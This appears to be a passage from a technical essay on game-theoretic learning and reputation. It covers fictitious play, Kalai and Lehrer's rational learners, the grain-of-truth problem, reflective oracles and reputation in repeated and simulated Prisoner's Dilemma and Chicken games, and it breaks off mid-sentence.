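Down is dominant for the row player. If she always plays it, the column player learns to reply with Left, and she gets 2. If she always plays Up, he learns to reply with Right, and she gets 3. By playing a dominated action, she teaches him a reply that leaves them both better off. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when several agents adapt to each other.

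Under fictitious play, the column player prefers Right once Up makes up more than a third of the moves he has seen. If he has seen Down ten times, the row player must play Up six times to make him switch to Right. Compared with always playing Down, each of those six rounds lowers her payoff by 1 and each later round raises it by 1, so she breaks even after twelve rounds. Because he only learns from her past moves, she can then easily exploit him by playing Up just over a third of the time and Down otherwise. He continues to play Right, and she averages nearly 3.67 per round while he averages about 0.67, less than the 1 he got when she always played Down.

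A player who only teaches has a problem too, because she needs to know how the other player learns. If both players only teach, each is trying to change the behaviour of someone who does not adapt. Demski draws on this point in his account of logical time. He thinks it is generally wise to shape the other player's incentives as well as to improve one's own score, but finds it difficult to say what doing both at once would mean.

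A common standard for learning rules ignores teaching. A player's regret for an action is what she would have earned by always taking it, minus what she did earn, with the opponent's moves held fixed. A no-regret rule makes average regret go to zero in the long run. Suppose a player in the repeated Dilemma cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent for 100 rounds and earns 300. Constant defection would have earned 500 against the same 100 cooperative moves, so her regret is 200. But the opponent would have retaliated after the first round, so she would have earned 5 in that round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. As Shoham and colleagues point out, the standard requires constant defection in this game and so rules out cooperation through tit for tat.

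How strong this objection is depends on what the learning is for. Shoham and colleagues distinguish several purposes, including computing equilibria, describing how people learn and designing agents that earn high rewards. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that only some of these purposes matter for economics. If fictitious play is just a calculation, the imagined column player is a set of counts, so there is nobody to teach. Teaching matters in logical time only if the real opponent's choice depends on what the agent does at earlier stages. The choice does depend on this if the opponent simulates those stages, but not if each agent imagines the whole history in private.

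### Why agents based on logical induction defect

Demski makes the same objection to agents that use logical induction. They approach correlated equilibria, and so defect in the Dilemma, because they consider only the payoff of the current decision. When such an agent defects, its opponent learns from this and becomes less likely to cooperate later. The agent may predict this effect, but however many stages it has studied, it ignores the effect when choosing. Shoham and colleagues report the same result for regret matching, a simple no-regret rule, under which the overall frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

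An agent of this kind also has to learn about actions it never takes. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that simply maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails for this reason. Occasional random actions can fix this, but they consider it unsatisfactory to require a rational agent to randomise. Randomising also causes a problem in the Dilemma. If two identical agents randomise independently, each tries cooperation on days when the other is no more likely than usual to cooperate. Both then learn that defection gives a higher payoff, even though they would do better if both cooperated.

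### Kalai and Lehrer's rational learners

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who plan ahead can learn to predict each other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out the theorem, which has four main assumptions:

- The players repeat a game indefinitely, and everyone sees all the past actions.
- Each player knows her own payoffs and starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might use in the whole repeated game. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
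- Each player uses the strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff, given her beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

All the players' forecasts of future play become nearly correct after some finite time, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. From then on, they play almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This is a much better result for Demski than convergence to an equilibrium of the base game, because cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

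Kalai and Lehrer's example uses strategies that punish any defection by defecting for ever, but differ in when, if ever, they defect first. Suppose each player gives probability 1/2 to the strategy that never defects first, 1/4 to the one that starts defecting in round 2, 1/8 to the one that starts in round 3, and so on. After ten cooperative rounds, each player's confidence that the other will never defect first has risen from 50% to 99.8%.

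With a discount factor of 0.9 and the usual payoffs, defecting while the other player is still cooperating yields at most 1.4 from that round on, as it does against grim trigger. Continued cooperation yields at least 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.95, even if the other player has a 50% chance of defecting at once. Each player's best reply is therefore never to defect first. The other player gave this strategy a probability of 1/2, so the grain of truth condition holds. Players with more pessimistic beliefs would start defecting earlier, but their best replies would also be in the class. The theorem is compatible with both cooperation and defection, depending on the initial beliefs.

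The players don't need stationary opponents. An opponent may learn, retaliate or change its behaviour completely in round 1,000, as long as the other players gave its strategy for the whole game positive probability from the start. If a single policy covers all of an agent's stages, this suits logical time well, since an agent with more thinking time will often act differently.

The theorem carries over directly to recursive joint simulation, because a rational learner's strategy is one of the strategies that the equivalence with repeated games covers. But the real agents may have to act before the theorem's conclusion applies to them. If forecasts become accurate only after *T* rounds, the real agents have seen that many rounds with probability *p*^*T*. For *T* = 100, this is 37% if *p* is 0.99 and 90% if *p* is 0.999.

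In Demski's picture, agents see only a statistical summary of the logical past, and two agents may summarise different pasts. Meulemans and colleagues report a later theorem by Kalai and Lehrer for players who observe only part of what happens. It guarantees only an approximate subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player does well according to her own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. Her beliefs can still be badly wrong about actions she never takes. For example, a player who is convinced that any departure from her routine would be a disaster will never try one, so she will never find out that she is wrong. By reasoning, however, an agent may be able to calculate the result of a departure without risking a payoff.

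### Why a grain of truth is hard to secure

It is hard for both players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth at once. Suppose player 1 considers some class of strategies possible for player 2 and works out her best reply. Player 2's beliefs have to include that reply. If they do not, adding it changes his beliefs and may change his own best reply to one that player 1's class does not contain. Meulemans and colleagues describe this circularity as the core of the problem. Avoiding it requires a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

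John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) showed how serious the conflict is. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match, while player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1's beliefs let her learn to predict any rule in a certain class, and her best reply to these beliefs is a definite rule in the same class. A varied class will also contain the rule "work out what player 1 will do and show the opposite". If player 2 uses it, player 1 loses every round. But she can learn to predict this rule, and then her best reply will match his coin and win. She can't both lose every round and win, so her best reply must lie outside the class.

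Nachbar proved that a similar conflict arises in a large class of repeated games. If the players can learn to predict any opponent whose strategy comes from a suitably varied set, then at least one of them has no best reply to its beliefs in that set. His theorem doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's. The grim-trigger example avoids the conflict because its class of strategies is narrow and contains no rule that defeats a learner's predictions.

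In the simplest version of Demski's picture, each agent avoids circularity by predicting an opponent with less thinking time. But at the real stage both agents have the same amount of time, so neither can run its actual opponent to the end. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related limit for their own learners. Under mild conditions, a learner that takes account of every hypothesis computable within a given time bound cannot itself run within that bound, so two such learners with equal resources cannot each include the other among their hypotheses.

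### The answer from reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, which can predict even programs that consult them, can resolve Nachbar's conflict. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such oracles exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses them to define a class of environments that can contain other equally powerful Bayesian agents. Every agent with a suitable prior over this class has a grain of truth.

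In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on a different kind of learner. Their class consists of all the strategies that a randomising program can carry out with access to the oracle. It includes every computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs about the class. Bayesian players with such beliefs therefore meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any known repeated game.

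Nachbar's argument fails here because the oracle's answers can be random. In Matching Pennies, player 1 can ask the oracle which side of the coin player 2 is more likely to show. If player 2 were certain to show heads, player 1 would show tails, and player 2 would then prefer tails. In the consistent solution, each player shows heads with 50% probability, and the oracle chooses at random between equally good answers. Player 2 can predict player 1's probability perfectly and still cannot reliably do the opposite of what player 1 does. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that mixed equilibria appear this way, since nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomise.

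They also cover players who don't know the game. These players use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. With some strategies of this kind, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best reply approaches 1 in any computable game.

The oracle solves the problem of mutual prediction, but the rounds in the theorem are still rounds of real play with real payoffs, not stages of reasoning. The players consult the oracle instantly, so neither thinks before the other. An ordinary computer can only approximate the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that a computable sequence of guesses can converge to the right probabilities, but in general nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. One could treat the successive guesses as stages, but the theorem guarantees nothing about agents who stop after any particular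 number of guesses.

### Learners that hold hypotheses to their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the requirement that an agent have beliefs about every strategy. For each decision in a sequence, their boundedly rational inductive agent picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

Such an agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must justify rejecting it by testing it, which means following its recommendation on some occasions and adding up the rewards minus the promises. If the agent rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, this total must fall without limit.

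To show that a computer can satisfy both conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that holds an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has a budget and bids up to the reward it predicts. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Every hypothesis keeps receiving small allowances, which give it another chance, but the total handed out per decision shrinks towards zero.

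Their theorem about games concerns two such agents that play the same game repeatedly. A player's pure maximin is the most she can guarantee herself with a single definite action, which is 1 in both the Dilemma and Chicken. The theorem is that, for any probability distribution over pairs of actions that gives each player more than her pure maximin, there are two such agents whose long-run frequencies of play come arbitrarily close to that distribution. Conversely, every such agent gets at least its pure maximin on average, as long as its hypotheses include the simplest ones.

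The agents can therefore learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues say that this result is unrelated to the folk theorems for repeated games, despite the resemblance. Their agents, like fictitious players, care only about the current reward, so they gain nothing by building a reputation or teaching their opponents.

Cooperation can survive or break down depending on when the agents run their tests. Suppose both cooperate on nearly all days and estimate a reward of 3. A hypothesis recommends defection and promises 4, so each agent has to test it repeatedly. If the other agent also defects on the test days, each test earns 1 instead of 4, and the hypothesis's total shortfall grows by 3. Both agents can then reject it forever. If the other agent cooperates on the test days, defection earns 5, which is more than the hypothesis promised. The agent then has to raise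 its estimate or change its behaviour, and cooperation breaks down.

The theorem thus shows that suitably matched agents can cooperate, but not that two typical agents will. The definition gives the agents no reason to coordinate their tests, and the theorem also allows nearly constant defection, provided each player gets slightly more than 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play can converge to mixed Nash or correlated equilibria.

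Stages of reasoning fit this theory unusually well in one respect, because the theory assumes that an agent cares only about its own short game, and an agent with little thinking time may do so. But the agent needs a reward after each decision, which in an imagined game it would have to calculate from both players' moves. It also needs to make endlessly many decisions, because both conditions concern the long run. An agent that stops after a thousand stages could satisfy them however it had behaved up to then.

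### Learning that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's. An ordinary Bayesian player treats her choice as separate from the world she is learning about. An "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes that include its own behaviour, so its choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do. If these beliefs contain a grain of truth and never entirely rule out any of the agent's own actions, such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent's policy is then best by its own beliefs, including beliefs about similarity, and its forecasts of actual play are nearly correct. If the agents see no link between their own policies and those of others, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

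In one of their examples, two identical agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and give no weight to future payoffs. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same wide range. Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against any other agent, however likely that agent is to cooperate. Each agent therefore cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

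Because the agents are identical, they always make the same move, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Let *m* be the initial probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in every round so far against a defector. After several rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)*m*).

Suppose that α is 0.3 and that *m* falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.4 over the first three rounds. The agents' confidence rises from 30% to 42%, 49% and 52%, so they defect three times and then cooperate forever. If *m* instead never falls below 1/2, the agents always defect, because their confidence never exceeds 46%.

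Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting value because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also construct an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing other users of the same predictor, so it has a grain of truth without needing a reflective oracle. Because it favours short descriptions, it always predicts some link between its own policy and its environment.

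Of these results, the example about copies requires the least of a stage of reasoning. The history isn't used to reward or punish anyone, and future payoffs have no weight, so it doesn't matter that imagined rounds have no payoffs. The agents only need to see that their earlier decisions matched, and a few stages can be enough. But as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, the agents must treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, so Lewis could accept every number in the example and still defect.

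## Whether results about reputation carry over

In Chicken, a driver wants her opponents to believe that she never swerves. If the game is repeated, she might try to create this belief by going straight round after round. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that the standard model gives opponents no reason to be convinced, because the rest of the game looks the same after every history. Ten rounds of going straight therefore do not make an eleventh more likely.

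Economists therefore add a small doubt about the player's type. She is probably "normal", with the usual payoffs, but with low probability she is a committed type, which follows a fixed rule regardless of the payoff. A normal player can then gain by acting like the committed type. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, models with such doubts often make sharp predictions about payoffs where the standard model yields only a folk theorem.

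### Cooperation before a known last round

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) wanted to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for much of a finite game, even though backward induction from a known last round implies that rational players always defect. In their model, the column player assigns a small probability *q* to the row player being a machine that can only play tit for tat, rather than a rational player.

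If the row player departs from tit for tat, it becomes common knowledge that she is rational, and both players defect from then on. With the payoffs used here, departing gets her at most 4 more than mutual defection would.

Her gain from continuing to imitate the machine depends on how many rounds remain. The column player can cooperate until she defects against him. This earns him 2 more per round than mutual defection if she is the machine, and costs him at most 1 if she isn't. With *n* rounds left, he can therefore expect to gain at least 2*qn* − 1, or 2*q*(*n* − 1) − 2 if he has just defected and must first win back her cooperation. While she plays tit for tat, her total never falls more than 5 below his. She may also lose 1 in the current round, so imitation gains her at least 2*q*(*n* − 2) − 8. This is more than 4 if

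*n* > 2 + 6/*q*.

With *q* = 1%, she imitates the machine while more than 602 rounds remain. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that another would improve on, neither defects while more than 603 rounds remain, so in a game of 10,000 rounds they cooperate in at least the first 9,397. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose. In one of their examples, where the row player is almost certainly the machine, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although they would expect it only in the final round.

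Cooperation can last until near the end even if the column player knows that the row player is rational, as long as her rationality is not common knowledge. If she isn't sure that he knows, she keeps imitating the machine in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits too. The same holds if she knows that he knows but he isn't sure that she does, and so on.

The type of doubt also matters. If the column player suspects only that the row player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting him, and it is common knowledge that the column player has ordinary payoffs, both defect in every round. If each has this suspicion about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so. There are also equilibria without long-run cooperation.

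### Eleven crashes

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays only once, so cares only about the present round, but has seen all the earlier ones. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability to the long-lived player being a type that always takes the pure action she would most like to commit to. If she is patient enough, she then gets nearly as much in every Nash equilibrium as she would if she could bind herself to that action.

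In Chicken, this action is going straight. Suppose that opponents start with a probability of 1% that the driver is committed to going straight, and that she goes straight in every round. With these payoffs, an opponent may fail to swerve only if he expects "straight" with probability 2/3 or less. The committed type goes straight for certain, so by Bayes' rule her action then multiplies the probability of that type by at least 1/(2/3) = 1.5. In other rounds this probability does not fall. It can never exceed 1, so the number *k* of rounds in which opponents fail to swerve must satisfy

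0.01 × 1.5^*k* ≤ 1,

which means that *k* is at most 11.

In the worst case, the driver crashes in the first eleven rounds and gets 5 in every later round, for a total of 5*p*¹¹. This is about 4.5 if *p* is 0.99 and 1.6 if *p* is 0.9. A normal driver can always play this way, so no Nash equilibrium gives her less. Without the doubt about her type, one equilibrium has her swerve in every round and get 1.

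| Initial probability of the committed type | Most rounds without a sure swerve | Bound at *p* = 0.9 | Bound at *p* = 0.99 | Bound at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 11 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| One in a million | 34 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

A bound below 1 is useless, since the driver can get at least 1 by swerving. If she is very patient, even a one-in-a-million initial probability that she is the committed type is enough to give a useful bound. Mailath and Samuelson emphasise that the bound depends only on the probability of this one type, however many other strange types opponents consider possible.

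### What opponents can see

The count of eleven assumes that opponents observe every action correctly. Mailath and Samuelson present a proof by Olivier Gossner that also covers mistaken observations. It measures the error in an opponent's forecast by relative entropy,

Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the true probability of seeing signal *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the probability he gave it. If the driver always goes straight, the expected errors over all rounds add up to at most −log 0.01, or about 4.6. With perfect observation, a forecast that lets an opponent go straight has an error of at least log 1.5, or about 0.41, which again gives a limit of eleven such rounds. If each observation is correct 90% of the time, the smallest such error is about 0.19, so there can be about 25 such rounds on average. If observations are correct only two times in three, there can be about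 180. A sufficiently patient driver still benefits, but she needs to be much more patient.

Noise can also make a reputation temporary. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved this in 2004 for players who would like to depart from the committed type's action once others trust them. For example, a firm might get 2 per round by working hard for a trusting customer and 3 by working less hard. If customers see only noisy signs of effort, a normal firm can sometimes slack, because customers may attribute a bad sign to chance. But customers know the firm is tempted to slack, so they expect somewhat different signs from a normal firm than from a committed one. After enough observations, they become almost certain that a normal firm is normal.

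A reputation for going straight in Chicken need not fade like this. Once opponents swerve, going straight is also the best action for a normal driver. She then behaves just as the committed type would, so opponents learn nothing more about which type she is.

Short memories can instead let a firm repeatedly build a reputation and then exploit it. In Mailath and Samuelson's simplified version of a model by Qingmin Liu, each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous round. A normal firm slacks whenever it worked hard last time, and otherwise works hard half the time. This keeps working because customers start with a probability of at least 1/2 that the firm is committed, and never see enough to find out. Oesterheld's program for playing the Dilemma also has access to only one earlier round, so a similar cycle might arise against it.

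Sometimes opponents never see the relevant behaviour. If customers don't buy, they can't find out how hard the firm would have worked. An equilibrium then exists in which nobody ever buys, even though customers assign a small probability to the firm being committed to hard work. Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure, because a driver who leaves the traveller in the desert never learns whether he would have paid. Simulation has an advantage over real repetition here, because the driver can simulate a ride she doesn't give. She must simulate the traveller's choice in town directly, however, because if she simulates only the encounter, her simulated self may also drive on.

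### A patient opponent

Unlike an opponent who plays only once, a patient opponent cares about later rounds, so he may not give the best reply even to an action he firmly expects. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with the following game, in which one payoff can vary and is set here at −6.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −6, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

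The row player would like a reputation for playing Top, because the column player's best reply is Left, which gives both players 10. The column player assigns a 10% probability to the row player being a type that always plays Top, and another 10% to an "enforcer", which plays Top as long as the column player alternates between Left and Right, and otherwise switches to Bottom forever.

In one equilibrium, the row player plays Top in every round, and the column player expects this but still alternates. The column player averages about 9.5 by alternating and could expect at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 if he stopped. The row player averages only 2. As long as the column player alternates, he knows what action he will face but not which type, and he can't find out the type without risking the punishment.

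Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, found a class of games in which such fears don't matter. In these games, the action a player would most like to commit to also holds the other player to his minmax value. Since no punishment can push him below that value, a reputation for the action guarantees her nearly her full commitment payoff. Chicken belongs to this class, because a driver who always goes straight holds the other to 1. The Dilemma does too, but there the action is defection, and a reputation for it guarantees only the 1 that a player can secure anyway. To sustain cooperation, the committed type has to respond to the other player's behaviour, as tit for tat does.

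Outside this class, Mailath and Samuelson report a weaker bound by Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas. The opponent eventually chooses a reply that gives him at least his minmax value, though it may not be his best reply. In their example, two players want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet, the player who prefers that place gets 3 and the other gets 1, and if they don't, both get 0. A player with a reputation for always going to the place she prefers is guaranteed only 9/4.

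More elaborate types can guarantee much more. Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas considered a type that demands a particular pattern of play and punishes each departure for longer than the last. In the Dilemma, the pattern could require the column player to cooperate in every round while the row player defects in two rounds out of three. If the column player is patient and gives this type any positive probability, a far more patient row player can get nearly 4.33, while the column player gets little more than 1. Evans and Thomas note that a machine with a finite number of internal states cannot carry out this strategy, since the punishments can become arbitrarily long. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which types a player thinks possible, and Mailath and Samuelson say that the field needs a better account of which types are likely.

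### When both players are equally patient

Schmidt's result and those just described assume that the player with the reputation is much more patient than her opponent. This helps her in Chicken because a more patient opponent has more to gain by holding out. He gets 1 less from each crash than from swerving. But if she is normal and gives in for good, he gains 4 in every round from then on, which is worth about 400 if his continuation probability is 0.99. He may therefore hold out even if the chance that she gives in is only about one in 400 per round.

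The probability that she is committed then grows by only about 0.25% when she goes straight again, compared with at least 50% when each opponent plays only once. It could take about 1,800 crashes to raise it from 1% to near certainty. The number of crashes grows in proportion to both players' patience, so counting them never gives a useful bound.

Nevertheless, *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* proves that reputation can work between equally patient players. The result covers games in which, if one player commits to a particular action and the other plays his best reply, she gets the highest payoff possible without pushing him below his minmax value, and he gets exactly that value. Chicken is such a game, with a payoff of 5 for the committed driver and 1 for the other. So if only one driver might be committed, her payoff approaches 5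 as *p* approaches 1.

An informal argument suggests why the opponent gives in sooner than the limit on the number of crashes allows. Enough crashes would convince him, so there is a latest time at which he might still hold out. Shortly before that time, a normal driver would be about to win, so she would not give in. The opponent can foresee this, so he has no reason to hold out then either. The latest time must therefore be earlier, and the same reasoning applies to that earlier time.

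### Reputation inside a simulation

Suppose two people each submit a program to a trusted operator, who runs recursive joint simulation on them. Neither has seen the other's program. A program's type is the rule it follows, and the prior over types is the other side's belief about which rule that is. The continuation probability *p* plays the role that patience has in a reputation model, and the simulated history is the observed conduct.

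Kovarik and colleagues use the equivalence with repeated games to derive a folk theorem, but they don't derive a theorem about reputation. Their result can be extended to reputation in one step, because every pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both settings and a committed type is a strategy. Suppose chance picks each agent's type before the procedure starts, and all copies of an agent share its type. Expected payoffs are then the same in both settings for every combination of types, and therefore on average over types, so the two settings have the same Nash equilibria. An agent inside the simulation updates its beliefs as a player in a repeated game would. The number of rounds it has seen is no evidence about types, because chance alone determines how many simulations the device runs.

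The result for equally patient players therefore carries over to Chicken. If one agent may be committed to going straight and *p* is close to 1, that agent gets nearly 5 on average in the real encounter.

The 1982 result carries over if the device chooses the number of stages at random, with every number from 1 to 10,000 equally likely. Such a device is possible because Kovarik and colleagues allow the chance of another simulation to vary with depth. Each stage then has the same chance of being the real one, so the procedure is equivalent to a Dilemma of 10,000 rounds with equal weights. If the agents are certain of each other's types, both real agents defect, because everyone knows the maximum number of stages. But if one agent assigns a 1% probability to the other being a tit-for-tat machine, the real agents cooperate with probability at least 94% in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium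 improves on.

Reputation would not help if the agents knew that only the 10,000th stage was real. A normal driver could go straight in all the earlier stages without risk, so doing so would not be evidence that she was committed. When any stage may be real, imitating the committed type is risky, because going straight against an opponent who hasn't yet given in could cause a real crash.

The bound for a series of short-lived opponents does not apply directly to two agents in the procedure. The device gives both the same *p*, and both care about the real outcome, so neither is more patient. The bound would apply if one of them treated every stage as the only one and played its best reply to what it expected the other to do there.

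To build a reputation against such an opponent in an ordinary repeated game, the driver may have to suffer eleven crashes before everyone swerves. In the procedure, only the outermost crash counts, and with *p* = 0.99 there is about a 10% chance that the device runs fewer than eleven simulations. In the worst case, she therefore has about a 10% chance of a single real crash and a 90% chance of getting 5.

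### Reputation in stages of thought

When agents merely reason about shorter versions of their encounter, the equivalence theorem does not apply, and whether reputations form is a matter of conjecture. One obstacle is that an agent's type has to stay the same across stages, but in Demski's picture agents at early stages may decide erratically. If an early version of the driver swerves even once, an opponent can rule out a type that always goes straight. The opponent would have to consider a type that occasionally makes mistakes, and would take longer to be convinced because the evidence about such a type is noisy.

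Access to code creates another difficulty, because it lets an agent work out its opponent's type by calculation. In the classical models, a player learns about types only by watching what others do. If the agent proves that the driver's program would swerve after a long enough run of crashes, the program's record of going straight no longer matters. Once the proof is common knowledge, the driver can't gain by pretending otherwise. A reputation can last only while the calculation is too hard to finish, or while the driver isn't sure that her opponent has finished it.

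But some agents may really be committed, such as updateless agents with a policy of going straight. If such agents exist, opponents have a reason to give the committed type positive probability, and other agents can exploit this by imitating that type. A genuinely committed agent doesn't need a record of earlier rounds if its opponent can read its policy, though whether it should commit so early is a separate problem. By contrast, Demski's traveller, who has already lied to the driver, needs to show that his type has changed.

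If an agent sees only a statistical summary of earlier stages in the logical past, reputations may also form slowly and then fade, as they do under noise. This could be more serious than in an ordinary repeated game, where a payoff bound is an average over all rounds and a firm can profit from a reputation it later loses. Agents who think for a long time and then act once receive a payoff only at a late stage, when a reputation for cooperation may already be gone.

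### One reputation or two

A predictor that only responds, like the one in Newcomb's problem, is the easiest kind of opponent to influence. An agent that uses logical induction and considers only its current decision is similar. If such an agent also updates on earlier stages and gives the committed type enough initial weight, a patient driver can get a payoff of nearly 5.

Two agents who both try to build a reputation can do very badly. Suppose that each driver in Chicken has a 1% chance of being committed to going straight, and that *p* is 0.99. In one equilibrium, they fight a war of attrition in which both go straight until one gives in, and from then on that driver swerves while the other goes straight. A normal driver risks 1 by holding out for another round, and gains about 400 if the other gives in. She is therefore indifferent between holding out and giving in when the other gives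 in with probability about 1/400 per round.

The chance that one of the two gives in is then about 1/200 per round, while the chance that the game ends is 1/100. About two times in three, the game ends before anyone gives in, which in recursive joint simulation means the real drivers crash. In the remaining third they average 3, so each expects about 1 overall, no more than a driver gets by giving in at the start. Making them more patient doesn't help, because each then gives in more slowly. If they took turns, they would get 3 each.

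A small difference in initial beliefs can change this result. Suppose one driver has a 2% chance of being committed and the other a 1% chance. In the war of attrition, the probabilities that each driver is committed have to reach 100% at the same time, since a normal driver who was sure that the other was committed would give in at once. The driver with the lower probability therefore gives in immediately half the time. If she does not, the probability that she is committed rises to 2%. The other driver's expected payoff is about 3, while hers is still about 1.

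This requires both drivers to know which of them is more likely to be committed. Agents who start from different beliefs or imagine different earlier stages may each think they have the stronger reputation. Each then expects the other to give in quickly, so both go straight.

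## Which equilibrium the agents reach

If stages of reasoning work like the rounds of a repeated game, agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once. But by the folk theorem they can also reach almost any other outcome that gives each of them more than their minmax value, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. With so many equilibria, agents may play their parts in different ones, as two drivers do when each expects the other to give in.

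Demski acknowledges this drawback in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. He writes that repetition reduces the problem of how two agents establish mutual trust to the problem of avoiding bad equilibria. He adds that one could say it turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt.

### From dilemma to stag hunt

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them may run after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives a hunter 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, 4 for hunting stag together and 0 for hunting stag alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a hunter who is sure that the other will cooperate wants to cooperate too. With these payoffs, she should hunt stag only if she is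 more than 75% confident that the other will.

Skyrms shows how repetition turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose the players of a repeated Dilemma have only two strategies, grim trigger and constant defection. With the payoffs used here, the row player's totals are as follows.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | *p* |
| **Always defect** | 5 − 4*p* | 1 |

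If *p* is above 1/2, each strategy is the best reply to itself, as in a stag hunt. A player who believes that the other uses grim trigger with probability *q* should use it too if

*q* > (1 − *p*)/(3*p* − 1).

The required confidence is 50% if *p* is 0.6, about 6% if *p* is 0.9 and about 0.5% if *p* is 0.99. Patient players need little confidence because a player who cooperates with a constant defector loses only 1, and only in the first round. In recursive joint simulation, she loses it only if the device rejects the first request. In a later essay, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Demski similarly compares tit for tat to a stag hunt in which a hunter whose partner fails to appear can still go after a rabbit.

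People seem to cooperate when they are patient enough. Breitmoser's *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (2013) reports earlier experiments in which people predictably cooperated once the discount factor passed a threshold. In his own analysis of 37,000 observations, people cooperated after mutual cooperation, defected after mutual defection and randomised otherwise.

If grim trigger and constant defection were the only options, patient agents would need very little trust to cooperate. But the repeated game has many cooperative strategies, and some are incompatible with each other.

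### Many stags

Demski's later essay illustrates this with two friends who want to meet at a pub. Alice prefers the Xavier and Bob prefers the Yggdrasil, but both care more about meeting than about which pub they go to. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff.

| | Bob: Xavier | Bob: Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice: Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can both want to cooperate and still fail because their strategies belong to different equilibria. Suppose Alice will defect forever unless Bob cooperates in every tenth round while she defects, and Bob makes the same demand of her in the same rounds. In the tenth round both defect, each sees the other break the rule, and they never cooperate again.

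Demski observes that both players would then prefer even a very bad equilibrium that they shared. In what he calls mutual blackmail, for instance, both almost never cooperate, and each threatens to stop cooperating altogether if the other visibly changes how often it cooperates.

### Every tenth simulation

A shared equilibrium can also favour one side. Kovarik and colleagues mention a rule that two agents could enforce in recursive joint simulation. Both agents cooperate unless the number of nested simulations they have seen is divisible by ten, in which case the row agent defects and the column agent must still cooperate. If either agent departs from the rule, both defect at every later stage. Zero is divisible by ten, so the row agent exploits the column agent at the first stage and again after every ten simulations.

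The probability that the real encounter falls on one of these stages is

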